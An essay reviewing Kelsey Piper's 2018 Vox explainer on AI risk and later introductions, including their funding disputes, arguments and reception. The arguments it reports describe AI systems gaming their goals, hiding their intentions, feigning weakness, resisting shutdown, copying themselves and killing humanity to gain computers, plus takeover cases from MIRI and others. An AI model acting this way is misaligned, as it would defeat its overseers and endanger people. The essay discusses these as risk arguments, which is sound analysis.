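# Explainer journalism on AI risk: Kelsey Piper's 2018 Vox article and its successors

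## How the 2018 article came to be written

*The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* is an explainer by the American journalist Kelsey Piper, published by the news site Vox on 21 December 2018. An explainer introduces a subject to readers without background instead of reporting one news event. Piper uses nine questions and more than 5,000 words to explain why some researchers think advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. People still use the article as an introduction. The EA Handbook (2020), a set of readings on effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good through evidence and argument), puts it near the start of the chapter on AI. The EA Forum's *Kelsey Piper* records that many people have praised it as rigorous yet accessible. Both sources belong to the movement Piper comes from, so they are better evidence that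 the article helped people who already cared than that it won over people who did not.

Several terms recur in writing on AI risk. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people actually want. It is difficult partly because of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal wording of its goal in a way its designers did not want, as when a game-playing program hacks the game to give itself a high score. Some forecasts include recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. If this happened quickly enough, the result would be a hard takeoff, a very fast jump from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. Anyone writing about AI for the public also has to decide how much to use anthropomorphism,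 the description of a machine in words for human thoughts, feelings or social life.

### Future Perfect and its grant

The article appeared in Future Perfect, a section inspired by effective altruism that Vox had launched that October to cover large, neglected problems. The idea for the section came out of an old argument between two Vox journalists, Dylan Matthews and the site's co-founder Ezra Klein. In *Future Perfect*, a 2019 talk at an effective altruism conference, Piper said that when the two covered Senate procedure together at the Washington Post, Matthews would ask whether any of it was important. Klein would reply that if they covered what was really important, they would write only about malaria.

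A one-year grant from the Rockefeller Foundation let them try. It paid for new writers, an editor and a social media manager, and allowed Matthews to move off the politics beat. Piper described the terms in *Kelsey Piper on whether journalists have room to write about important things* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. The foundation gave little editorial direction, set no page-view requirement and did not pay by the article. Vox kept the advertising revenue, but the section did not need a certain number of readers to survive, whereas many other Vox departments had targets to meet.

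The grant only partly insulated Piper from the pressure to attract readers, and she admitted to watching the live reader counts. Her typical article drew 15,000 to 20,000 readers and a very good one 100,000, while a write-up of a global development study might draw 2,000. Articles on AI did fairly well. In the 2019 talk, Piper guessed that without grants the section would have shifted towards AI and plant-based meat and dropped some of the stories that few people read. So the grant probably had less effect on whether Vox covered AI than on how long a writer could spend on one article about it.

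Piper was already involved in effective altruism when she joined Future Perfect. According to the EA Forum, she had founded Stanford Effective Altruism as a student, and she then led the writing team at a recruiting company. She told Wiblin and Harris that she took the job "for EA reasons", and that she would not expect an AI desk to do much good if its editors had not looked for that background when hiring. She also insisted that Future Perfect was not an effective altruist outlet, and said it would report the story if GiveWell, the charity evaluator it often recommended, turned out to be buying yachts with donations.

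### Ten questions from an editor

Piper usually sent her editor about three story ideas a day, and he picked one or two. She then wrote to and called experts, drafted the piece and tried to file it before going home. The same day, she and her editor finished editing the previous day's story. She published about four articles a week, but the AI article took several weeks to write and several more to revise. The Future Perfect section was less than ten weeks old when the article came out, so the work must have spanned much of that time.

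The article began with about ten questions about AI risk that Piper's editor wrote down, including whether people could just turn the AI off, whether AI can really get that smart, and what it would even do. Piper found the article much easier to write as answers to a reasonable person's doubts. The list also helped her avoid a fault she saw in her own drafts, where she tended to answer the questions she had in the morning from the perspective of what she knew by the evening. News stories have less need for such a list because the event gives the writer an order for telling it.

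An article built around a newcomer's questions has no natural place for how much safety researchers disagree among themselves, because a newcomer would not think to ask about it. Piper was aware of this gap. She told Wiblin and Harris that she did not know how much readers would gain from articles on slow and fast takeoff, or on how the safety team at OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, differed from the one at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a much older research group. She was still looking for a way to make such stories interesting.

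Piper learned the other rule in her training at Vox: "Assume that your audience is smart but knows nothing about the topic." A writer who follows it can make an argument with several steps without talking down to readers, but has to explain each step from scratch, which takes more words and leaves specialists with little that is new to them. This accounts for the article's length. Piper could have had 8,000 words but thought the extra ones would not add understanding.

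Piper also wrote the article without a news event to draw readers to it. Her most-read article at the time of the interview, which explained why billionaires do better not to run for president, had appeared on the day of an announcement by Howard Schultz, the former head of Starbucks. The AI explainer could instead attract readers for years, which Vox valued, but its account of the technology might go out of date while people were still sharing it.

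Klein taught Vox's staff to put the opposing view in its strongest form and then say who was right, whereas a conventional reporter might quote one worried researcher and one unworried researcher and stop there. Piper could therefore argue for a position, and she started from failures people could already see in existing systems. She thought a hard takeoff quite likely but did not make her argument depend on it, which helped with Matthews, who had been a public sceptic until then. Readers of such a piece get a conclusion but have to trust the writer's judgement of which objections deserved an answer. Piper also checked her own facts, with no team to catch mistakes, and when Wiblin asked what she liked least about Vox, she first named the shortage of fact-checkers.

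### What one article could do

Piper did not expect the article to change many minds on its own. She told Wiblin and Harris that there are "very few complicated ideas" for which one 2,000-word article lastingly changes how a reader understands the world. At best, it makes some people curious enough to read more.

Piper put more weight on stigma. When a student reads the case for AI safety and decides to work on it, her family may already have heard of the idea and be glad that somebody is working on it, as they would be if she were making organ donation safer. Or they may think of "that weird Silicon Valley, apocalypse cult thing". Piper believed that this difference decides what some people do with their careers, and that an article had done most of what it could if it gave the ordinary Vox reader a vague sense that somebody should be working on the problem.

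This theory is modest, and I think most readers would find it plausible, but nobody has measured it, and Piper herself called it very hard to quantify. Future Perfect did have a figure for another of its subjects. Donors who named Vox as their reason gave about $250,000 through GiveWell in 2018, though the section existed for only the last months of that year. There was no such count for AI. A year later, Piper still hoped that some people would one day turn up at conferences because of what they had read in the section.

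Wiblin also raised the concern that publicity might do harm by encouraging companies and countries to race for powerful AI. Piper replied that she tried to make the subject "as un-sexy as possible". She left out the talk of ending death and settling the galaxy, and stressed that a system nobody can control will benefit nobody, including its makers. In The TED AI Show's *The magic intelligence in the sky* (2025), an episode of Vox's podcast series "Good Robot", Piper described a similar effect from the warnings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder. He had said for years that superhuman AI would be both powerful and very hard to get right, but many people took in only that it would be powerful, and wanted it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has credited Yudkowsky with the company's existence.

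In the 2019 talk, Piper described a different way for publicity to go wrong. She worried that journalism would persuade many people of a simple story about AI, in which technology companies are likely to do something stupid and governments should regulate them first. She thought people needed to believe a harder story, in which anyone who builds advanced AI, whether a company, a government or a charity, runs into unsolved technical problems and gets bad results even under rules that looked very cautious. If the simple story won, campaigners would be obstructive and use up the public's goodwill without making anyone safer. Explainers are more exposed to this risk than most writing because the simple story has a culprit and a remedy and is easy to retell, while the harder one takes most of the 5,000 words to explain. Piper offered no evidence about which story her own readers had taken away,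 but she asked the effective altruists in the audience to email her if an article seemed to be doing more harm than good.

### Advocacy and donors

Piper's request is easy to criticize. A grant-funded section hired a member of a movement to explain the movement's concerns, and she asked the movement to tell her when she got something wrong. Critics of this kind of journalism call it advocacy paid for by interested donors. They object to both the writer's loyalties and the donors' money, and one objection could be right even if the other is wrong.

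Vox has been fairly open about Piper's loyalties. In the "Good Robot" episode, she told the host, Julia Longoria, who was visiting her at home, that at fifteen she had found the rationalists, the online community around Yudkowsky's blog, through a Harry Potter story he had written to attract readers to it. She met several of the people she now lives with through that community. The episode does not mention donations, but Vox's author page *Kelsey Piper* has a general notice that Future Perfect may cover organisations to which its writers have given money, and will disclose this where it is relevant. The notice names no recipients, so readers cannot learn from it whether MIRI is one of them. Piper is close to the rationalists but does not fully agree with Yudkowsky. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of a book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, she accepted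 about half of their case and said she had been disputing the rest with Yudkowsky for years.

The charge that funders shaped the coverage is weak for 2018. The Rockefeller Foundation had no special interest in AI risk or effective altruism, and it declined to renew its grant because the project lay outside its usual work. Piper said in 2019 that Future Perfect would probably refuse direct funding from Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest grant-maker, or from the Centre for Effective Altruism. Her reason was that readers, "and possibly us", would feel less free. She was making a considerable admission that a donor can influence coverage without giving instructions.

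In August 2022 the section accepted $200,000 for a reporting project from the family foundation of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist. Fortune (2022) reports that the same foundation made a $5 million grant to the investigative newsroom ProPublica. When Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed that November, Vox put the project on hold. Mediaite's *Vox Media to Return Most of Grant* reports that Vox intended to give the balance to a restitution fund if one was set up. Matthews disclosed the grant in an article about the collapse, which a writer at Defector dismissed as "an arrogant defense of EA". The grant came more than three years after Piper's explainer, and it did not secure Bankman-Fried favorable coverage from Vox. Reason quotes messages in which he agreed with Piper, who was reporting for Vox, that his talk of ethics was "mostly a front".

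In 2025 the same quarrel broke out over the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays the salaries of early-career reporters and places them in newsrooms. NBC News had run a story by a Tarbell fellow about accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence its critics, including the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Roush (2025), in *How AI coverage has been funded by AI critics*, quotes the news site Semafor's report that OpenAI complained privately to NBC because the institute also funds Tarbell. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* made the broader accusation that a network of donors was paying to "insert reporters in major newsrooms". Open Philanthropy is the largest of these donors.

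The Examiner's evidence is weaker than its headline suggests. It reviewed the work of the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation came up often, as one would expect from an AI fellowship, but it did not compare them with other reporters on the beat. Its list of suspect topics includes deepfakes, cheating and the energy use of data centres, which newspapers cover without prompting from effective altruists. It also faults The Argument, which took $1 million from Open Philanthropy, for a "positive review" of a book on AI and extinction. If this refers to Piper's review, the description is odd, because she calls the book important but not very good.

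Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, answered that the centre keeps "strict editorial independence from all funders and donors" and that fellows and their newsrooms have complete autonomy. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* also describes the fellows as editorially independent. NBC had disclosed the institute's funding alongside the story, and the Washington Examiner acknowledges that fellows' articles go through the same fact-checking as other articles. These points are a good answer to the suspicion that donors dictate what a story says, but they don't address donors' influence on which subjects get covered. Paying for sixteen reporters to write about AI, up from seven the year before, produces more coverage of AI even if the funder never interferes with a story, and the Rockefeller grant did the same for neglected problems. How much reassurance ordinary fact-checking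 provides also depends on the newsroom, since at Vox in 2019 it meant that Piper checked her own work.

Not all the interested donors fear AI. Vox Media has a partnership with OpenAI, which Longoria mentioned on air. The hosts of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, who criticise the industry, have read out a Future Perfect disclosure that the main funder of the BEMC Foundation, which backs Future Perfect, was an early investor in the AI company Anthropic. In September 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a programme of tools and training for journalism schools and news organisations. It had earlier bought a talk show, TBPN, and promised it editorial independence. The Decoder found that promise hard to reconcile with the show reporting to OpenAI's head of communications.

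## What the 2018 article argued and how its claims have aged

Readers who distrust Piper's loyalties can still check her reasoning, because the Vox article gives nearly every step of it. When she introduces MIRI, Piper also discloses that she donated to it in 2017 and 2018, a detail that Vox's general notice on donations leaves out.

She answers nine questions, in this order:

1. *What is AI?* It is the effort to make computers behave intelligently. Existing systems are narrow, meaning that they beat people only in particular fields such as chess, but they are becoming more general because programmers now let them learn instead of writing out the rules.
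2. *Can a computer ever match human intelligence?* Yes, and growing computing power may bring it sooner than sceptics expect.
3. *How exactly could it wipe us out?* It could pursue a goal its makers did not intend, with people in the way.
4. *When did scientists first start worrying?* They started in the early days of computing, with Alan Turing and his colleague I.J. Good.
5. *Why couldn't we just shut it off?* A capable system might hide its intentions or copy itself to other machines.
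6. *What are we doing about it?* A handful of organisations do technical work, and governments do almost nothing.
7. *Is it likelier to kill us all than climate change?* Most experts think so, Piper writes, though predictions about the climate are more certain.
8. *Could AI be benevolent?* Yes, if people first solve a hard engineering problem.
9. *How worried should we be?* Worried enough to start the research now.

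The article's conclusion is much milder than its opening. Piper begins with people who think AI could end life on earth, and finishes by saying that we should do our homework whether or not we should be afraid. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent can agree with that conclusion.

### From game glitches to extinction

Piper's main argument starts from the difference between what people tell a system to do and what they want it to do. Programmers reward a system for a measurable result, and it gets better at producing that result whether or not it is what they had in mind. Piper takes examples from a list of specification gaming by Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google's AI company DeepMind. In one experiment, researchers wanted simulated creatures to learn to jump and measured how far their feet rose above the ground. The creatures grew into tall poles and did flips. A program playing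 the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge found a bug that made a key reappear, which let it score more points. In another game, the platforms began to blink and the program collected nearly a million points, but the researchers could not explain why.

One of Piper's examples, a program that predicts which convicted people will reoffend, harms real people. It learns from the records of a justice system biased against black people and people on low incomes, so its predictions will probably be biased too. She argues that such failures do limited harm only because the systems are limited, and that the same kind of failure will do more damage if people give more powerful systems more to do.

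The last step comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* argued that almost any AI system will try to gain resources, become more efficient and resist being switched off, whatever its goal. Piper explains this with a chess program. The program takes an opponent's piece because that helps it win. A better method of judging positions and more computing power would also help it win. So would stopping somebody from turning the computer off in the middle of the game, which means the program could resist shutdown even if nobody programmed it to try to survive.

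The game examples are good evidence for the first part of this argument because they really happened and a reader can see at once what went wrong. But Piper claims too much when she also uses them to support Omohundro's conclusion. She writes that goal-driven systems will work to preserve themselves and accumulate resources, and that they "already do that" in the form of glitches in games. None of her glitches involves a program protecting itself or acquiring anything outside its game. The creatures that grew tall had only exploited a bad measurement.

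Omohundro's argument also needs assumptions that Piper mostly leaves unstated. The system has to make plans, and those plans have to account for the world beyond its task, including its own hardware and the people who might turn it off. An ordinary chess program chooses only among legal moves, and disabling the operator is not one of them. Piper's wording allows for this, since her program resists only if it detects the threat and has some way to stop it, but her argument depends heavily on those two conditions.

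The goal also has to be one that the system can always satisfy a little better. A program that maximises its chance of winning can always use another data centre, unless it is built to stop once its estimated chance is high enough. A defender of Omohundro could reply that capping the goal doesn't protect against this, because a system might keep acquiring resources to make sure that it has reached the cap. That worry is reasonable, but it applies only if the system's goal gives weight to very small gains in certainty and counts no downside to pursuing them.

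In Piper's most extreme scenario, a system has the goal of estimating some number with high confidence. It works out that it could be more confident if it had all the world's computers, and that a biological weapon would free them for its use, so it kills everyone and goes back to its calculation. The story shows clearly why a dangerous machine need not hate anybody, but it depends on several assumptions. The system must never regard its estimate as good enough, and must give no weight to human life. It must be able to make and release the weapon before anyone stops it, and to keep the power stations running once the people who maintain them are dead. Piper's game examples make it believable that programmers would write a goal with something important missing, but they have no bearing on the other assumptions. Piper says that this scenario keeps experts up at night, without naming any.

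Piper argues that an AI system capable enough to understand human values perfectly well would still pursue the goal it started with, even if people had meant something else. She is right that understanding what people want doesn't make a system pursue it. But her argument assumes that a system gets its goal before it learns to understand people. The order is closer to the reverse for today's language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing before their developers train them to behave in particular ways. That may make it easier to give a model the right goal, but developers can still reward the wrong thing.

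### Writing for doubters

When Wiblin and Harris asked how she had tried to make the article persuasive, Piper said she wanted readers who find the argument for a hard takeoff "complicated or sketchy" to be able to accept the case without it. The article does describe recursive self-improvement, but as a reason why powerful AI might arrive sooner than expected, and the argument about goals doesn't depend on that passage.

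Because Piper leaves out the hard takeoff, she has to address the possibility that systems improve gradually, so that people see small failures before large ones and have time to correct them. She gives a reason to think this would not be enough in her answer about the off switch. A capable system could predict what would make its operators nervous and avoid doing it. It could choose the answers least likely to get it shut down, or pretend to be less able than it was. In her version, people fail to intervene because the system deceives them, rather than because they run out of time, as in a hard takeoff.

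Piper also treated bias and long-term safety as parts of one problem, an idea she credits in the article to Rosie Campbell, who worked at Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley. Piper told Wiblin and Harris that while writing she had come to see the public debates about bias and transparency as "part of the same big picture" instead of a distraction from it. But she thought it would be misleading to exploit people's fear that a self-driving car will run down their grandmother in an argument about advanced AI.

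The parole program is closer to that limit than Piper suggests. It shows people getting something other than what they wanted from a system, but it makes no plans, and a more powerful version might just reproduce the bias in its records more exactly. Piper later separates the two problems again, comparing AI research to a climate field in which almost everyone manages today's droughts and wildfires and only a tiny team plans how to reverse the trend. Researchers who work on bias could fairly complain that she used their subject to introduce a different one.

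Piper often heard the objection that AI risk is an idea from people in Silicon Valley who think Silicon Valley will save or destroy the world. She told Wiblin and Harris that people in computing had raised the concern since the field's early days, that many of those working on it were at universities, and that polls found people in Silicon Valley less worried than the general public. Wiblin pointed out that a determined sceptic can dismiss the experts as self-important and the public as uninformed.

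The article's best material on this point is about Good, who worked with Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. In 1965 he wrote that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but in notes from shortly before his death in 2009, he suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". Good is hard to dismiss as a product of Silicon Valley, so it is odd that the article quotes Elon Musk in its second sentence.

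Piper tried to avoid describing AI as a prize but only partly succeeded. Most of the article covers what could go wrong, but in the answer about benevolent AI she writes that success could bring "decades or centuries of technological innovation all at once" and quotes DeepMind on what AI could do for the climate and healthcare. That answer would give some encouragement to an executive considering whether to join the race.

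### Sceptics and "most experts"

Piper is fair to people who think powerful AI is a long way off. She reports their view that programs still needed huge amounts of structured data and carefully chosen settings, and she accepts that self-driving cars were mediocre after billions of dollars of investment. She says the experts had reached no consensus.

Piper gives less room to people who reject the argument itself. She cites Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, only through the headline of an opinion piece denying that experts see superintelligent AI as a threat. She pairs it with an opposing headline from Russell and a co-author, without giving either side's reasons. She quotes Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, mainly for his concession that even a very unlikely and distant risk calls for some precautions, which supports her point that the two camps were closer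 than they looked. But LeCun also thought that people should not fear AI, and the article doesn't explain why.

The article's weakest sentence is in its answer about climate change, where Piper writes that "most experts in the AI field" think AI poses a much larger risk of human extinction than climate change does. Her reason is that analysts of existential risk consider climate change unlikely to cause extinction. But those analysts study threats to humanity as a whole, and few AI researchers do. Nor can we infer what AI researchers think about AI from what the analysts think about climate change, since a researcher might consider extinction from either cause too unlikely to be worth ranking. Piper would have needed a survey that asked AI researchers about both dangers. She could more easily have defended the claim that analysts of existential risk rank AI above climate change, though it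 would have impressed readers unfamiliar with that group less.

Vox did revise another strong claim about experts. The original article opened by saying that prominent figures and many AI researchers believe advanced AI, if deployed carelessly, "could end all life on earth". A later version says it "could permanently cut off human civilization from a good future". The original wording was still there on 27 December 2018, six days after publication. A Vox podcast episode from around the start of the Biden administration, *An A.I. wrote this title*, lists the article as updated on 15 October 2020. That is the most likely date for the change, though Vox did not say there what it had changed.

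The new wording is more accurate. The article doesn't explain why AI would kill plants and bacteria, and more researchers are likely to accept a claim that covers both extinction and lesser kinds of permanent ruin. The new wording is also vaguer. A reader new to the subject can picture the end of life on earth, but may not know what it means to cut a civilization off from a good future.

### Old claims in 2026

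Piper's general forecast about AI has held up better than her examples of its limits. She argued that many methods that had seemed to fail worked well with more computing power, and that breakthroughs often surprise experts in their own field. Matthews writes in *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026) that even most computer scientists did not anticipate how far deep learning, the method behind most of these advances, would go.

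Piper's statement that nobody knew how to design an AI that "reads a book and retains an understanding of the concepts" is now plainly out of date. In One Useful Thing's *What happens when AI reads a book*, the writer asked an AI to explain a book's themes to readers ranging from a first grader to a PhD student, and thought the summaries were good. A good summary may not prove understanding, but the writer was particularly interested in the AI's ability to apply the book's ideas to new situations, which is a harder test. For example, the writer asked how the book might help a dairy farmer in Wisconsin.

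The estimate of around 50 full-time technical safety researchers is out of date. Matthews mentions Redwood Research, a technical safety organisation, and the AI company Anthropic, neither of which existed in 2018.

Piper quoted a 2018 review's claim that public policy on artificial general intelligence arguably did not exist. That is no longer true. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce those models' risks. A company can hardly do that without safety staff, so the law partly addresses Piper's complaint that some organisations with major AI departments had no safety team.

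Piper thought it was probably a terrible idea to connect AI systems to the internet, but she expected companies to keep doing it because the internet was a rich source of training data and systems would need it to make money. Her forecast was correct for commercial products. OpenAI gave ChatGPT web browsing in 2023, and Anthropic gave its model Claude web search in March 2025.

Piper expected some developers to be careful and keep their AI off the internet. She warned that this would not be enough, because everyone would still be "at the mercy of the least cautious actor".

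### Early readers

The first responses came from people close to the subject. CHAI (2018), Russell's centre at Berkeley, announced the article on the day it appeared, under the heading "CHAI Influences Vox Article", and noted that Piper had quoted Russell and Campbell. The centre seems to have been pleased with the coverage, but it was publicising its own quotations and was not an independent judge of the article. The EA Newsletter (2019) recommended the article to effective altruists on 8 January. Piper told Wiblin and Harris that some readers were glad to have a clear explanation they could point other people to.

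The best-known convert was Matthews, who had criticised the movement's interest in AI in a 2015 Vox article. Wiblin recalled a tweet in which Matthews seemed to say he had changed his mind. Piper claimed only part of the credit. She said Matthews already believed that many problems deserve some resources, and had probably always been closer to her view than his public scepticism implied. As her colleague, he could also put his doubts to her in a way that ordinary readers could not.

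In his 2026 essay, Matthews attributes his change of view mostly to events. In 2015 he had assumed that if the danger were real, mainstream scientists, banks and insurers would already be responding to it, and he distrusted arguments that needed several leaps of imagination. Then the technology arrived, and people he had met at a conference that year turned out to have made the right bets with their careers. Matthews now works for the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, so he is no longer an outsider to the movement. Still, his account fits Piper's own view that one article rarely changes how someone understands the world.

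Detailed published criticism of the article is hard to find. Some effective altruists complained about other early Future Perfect articles, but they made an exception for Piper's. Critics of AI-risk journalism have mostly objected to its funding and its writers' loyalties, and have not challenged the article's "most experts" sentence or its step from game glitches to self-preservation.

Newcomers were still trying to read the article through the EA Handbook in the summer of 2025. Two commented that they could not finish it because Vox now required a subscription, and other users replied with a link to an archived copy.

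## Later introductions and what readers made of them

In 2022, when text generators could already write passable undergraduate essays, Piper wrote a second guide for Vox, *AI experts are increasingly afraid of what they're creating*. She replaced the nine questions of the 2018 article with one continuous argument, and she could now demonstrate part of it with an existing system. GPT-3, a text generator from OpenAI, wrote most of her opening paragraph, as she told readers soon afterwards.

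The guide includes a short history of deep learning, which trains large networks of artificial neurons on large amounts of data. Frank Rosenblatt trained a simple network to recognise patterns in 1958, but computers were too weak to take the idea much further. By the 2010s they were as much as a trillion times more powerful, and deep learning was beating other methods at tasks from translation to chess. Each version of GPT could do things the previous one couldn't, mostly because OpenAI had made it bigger. Piper argues that engineers could keep improving these systems without understanding them any better.

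Piper now had a better argument than in 2018, using a point from Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy. If developers reward a system for behaviour that looks good to them, it may learn to look good without doing what they intended. This argument fits systems whose goals come from training, and it gives readers a reason not to be reassured by a polite chatbot.

Piper illustrated the point by telling GPT-3 to play an AI bent on taking over humanity, with its "real thoughts" in brackets. When she offered it a job tutoring struggling readers, it accepted, and the bracketed text described a plan to use the pupils' data to control people. She then explained that GPT-3 was playing a role she had assigned and was not plotting to kill anyone. She thought the exchange showed that even a simple model can give assurances while producing different reasoning about harm. This is a modest result,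 since she had asked for both the assurances and the reasoning.

Piper also reported that DeepMind and OpenAI had safety teams, though critics said OpenAI's had little influence. LeCun, at Meta, saw nothing to worry about, and she again quoted his conclusion without giving his reasons.

### A survey and a careful reader

Piper had no survey to support her 2018 claim about "most experts", but in 2022 she quoted one from that summer. Of the machine learning researchers who responded, 48 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance that the effects of AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Piper also reported that the median respondent thought AI more likely to be good than bad. But she called the 48 percent "nearly half of the smartest people working on AI" and wrote as if they had all been estimating the chance of annihilation. The question covered any extremely bad outcome, and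 the result describes only the researchers who replied.

She left out that a quarter of the respondents put the chance at zero, which would have helped readers see how divided the field was. About half put the chance at 10 percent or more, and roughly another quarter were in between.

A reader who went through the guide point by point on the EA Forum mentioned the missing figure. The reader thought the guide was one of the best introductions for people unfamiliar with AI risk, but found other faults. Piper had written that college professors were "tearing their hair out" over AI essays, but the article she linked to was about how chatbots could, in theory, do homework. The reader also thought the guide made DeepMind look more careful than OpenAI, perhaps unintentionally.

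The reader's most useful complaint was about a quotation from Stuart Russell, who describes a system optimising a function of *n* variables when its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*. Such a system will often push the other variables to extreme values. For example, a factory program whose goal counts output but not the state of the river will pollute the river as much as it takes to raise output even slightly. Russell's sentence is exact, but the reader expected it to confuse people with no mathematics, and Piper gave no worked example. She relied on the comparisons that followed, to King Midas and the genie in the lamp, which are easier to remember but don't explain why the neglected variable goes to an extreme.

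### What researchers wanted to read

The same reader doubted that two analyses Piper linked to, by Cotra and by Joe Carlsmith, were the best ones to show AI researchers. A small pilot study from 2022 supports that doubt. Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed about 28 machine learning researchers eight introductory readings and talks, and asked how much they liked each one, agreed with it and learned from it. The researchers' order of preference was:

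1. Jacob Steinhardt, *More is Different for AI*
2. Vael Gates, a talk on researchers' perceptions of AI
3. Sam Bowman, an essay urging language researchers to engage with AI safety
4. John Schulman, *Frequent arguments about alignment*
5. Stuart Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine*
6. Paul Christiano, a talk on current work in AI alignment
7. Ajeya Cotra, *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*
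8. Joe Carlsmith, a talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI

Some of the gaps were so small that Gates and Burns treated second and third place as tied, and fourth and fifth as tied. Piper wrote none of the eight pieces. The researchers preferred technical pieces by people in their own field and asked for empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical arguments and an emphasis on fear. The pieces by Cotra and Carlsmith, which effective altruists tend to admire, came last.

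The result is weak evidence about how to write for the public. A machine learning researcher doesn't need an explanation of a neural network and can judge a technical claim, whereas a Vox reader would be unable to follow much of what the researchers liked best. The pilot also measured approval, not whether anyone understood more or changed their mind. One commenter noticed that the favourites tended to be less insistent about existential risk, so the ranking may partly reflect how little readers had to accept in each piece. Everyone read the pieces in a set order, which could have affected the scores.

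In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested for a change of mind. Field emailed about 1,090 people with machine learning experience and got 111 replies, two thirds of them from academics. Many respondents did not know basic AI safety terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the argument Piper took from Omohundro that AI systems will seek things like resources and survival whatever their goals. Only 21 percent knew the term well or fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The abstract wrongly gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it.)

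Field found that people who knew such terms worried more, and suggested that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than people), 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest. But the causation could easily run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Some respondents also worked on AI safety, and they were both more familiar with the terms and more worried.

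Field also gave each participant one of four short readings: a piece by Russell, two warnings in very different styles, or a WIRED article that mentioned neither extinction nor human-level AI. None produced a significant change of view. Only 87 people reached the readings, about 22 for each, so the survey could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result fits Piper's low expectations of a single article.

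### Shorter and blunter cases

MIRI's *The Problem*, which the institute published on its website in February 2025, is much blunter than either of Piper's guides. MIRI credits Rob Bensinger as the main writer, with major contributions from Mitchell Howe. They argue in five steps:

- AI will not stop at human ability.
- Superintelligent AI, which far exceeds people at everything, will very likely pursue goals.
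- Those goals will very likely be the wrong ones.
- Building such a system would therefore be lethal.
- Governments can prevent this by halting the work.

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" unless governments act aggressively soon. They ask for a worldwide ban, whereas Piper's 2018 article asked only for more research. Readers have to accept nearly all of MIRI's argument to support a ban.

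That makes overstatement damaging. Bensinger and Howe write that as soon as AI can do a task at all, or very soon afterwards, it "vastly outstrips any human's ability" to do it. When MIRI reposted the essay in August 2025 on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, a commenter objected that this was false of chess, Go, essay writing and much else. Someone defending the essay worked out that chess programs had taken about 40 years to go from matching people to far surpassing them, and conceded that the passage was "decidedly hyperbolic", but the sentence is still on MIRI's website.

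Commenters on *The Problem* then argued about what an introduction may leave out. If AI stays near human level for some years, people could study it, use it for safety research and learn from its failures. One critic thought three such years would make an AI takeover about a third as likely, but still put the risk at around 35 percent. A defender replied that newcomers don't raise this objection and that a brief explainer has no room for it. Another argued that slow progress doesn't remove the danger, and compared AI to a dragon. Somebody raising one can learn a lot while it is small, but the lessons have to hold the first time it is strong enough to burn the city. The critic answered that lessons have to carry over to any new situation and usually do, as when a machine built in America works in Australia. In the critic's view, MIRI would have to show that the change from weak to strong AI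 is the kind that makes lessons fail.

The critic is right about the writing, regardless of who is right about dragons. MIRI tells its readers that people will have little time to learn from mistakes, and readers will find this easier to believe if nobody mentions the years in which people might learn.

The writer Linchuan Zhang, known online as Linch (2026), thought most introductions had the opposite problem and contained too much. Linch listed six common faults on the EA Forum: extraneous details, overcomplicated analogies, answers to objections that only insiders raise, remarks about how the argument differs from other people's, a flavour of science fiction, and jargon. Linch's own attempt, *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps* (2026), makes these claims:

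- Companies are building systems that will surpass people at almost everything.
- Many of these systems will pursue goals in the real world.
- Nobody can specify or check those goals.
- This "can all end very badly".

Linch's piece, posted on LessWrong as *The simplest case for AI catastrophe*, runs to about 2,500 words, twice the intended length. Linch admitted that it still contained some extraneous details, insider objections and jargon. In the LessWrong comments, a sceptic who was planning a refutation praised it for saying "can" where others say "will". Linch replied that it was more direct than Piper's introductions and that many signs of uncertainty had been deliberately cut to make it more pleasant to read.

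Another reader questioned Linch's claim that in 2022 the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to be able to write simple Python functions until 2027. GitHub Copilot, a commercial product, could already do that in 2021. Linch had a survey to cite but left it out because explaining it would take more than a sentence. That was a poor choice, because a reader who remembered Copilot could reasonably have concluded that the figure was wrong.

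Ben Bradford's podcast *Are We Doomed?* presents AI risk to a general radio audience. Texas Public Radio's *A new NPR Network podcast asks the big question* (2026) lists AI among the podcast's subjects, along with nuclear war, asteroids and the Yellowstone supervolcano. WBUR's *New podcast 'Are We Doomed?' tackles humanity's biggest threats* (2026) describes the tone as humour and "even-handed optimism". For the AI episode, Bradford retold the argument of Katja Grace, whose group AI Impacts ran the survey Piper had quoted. Grace (2026), in *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes*, was thrilled with the result, though she was judging a version of her own case. She added that she had long wanted more good short accounts of the risk but kept putting off writing one. The series may also reduce the stigma that concerned Piper, because AI risk sounds less like a cult's idea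 when a public radio host discusses it with other recognised threats such as asteroids.

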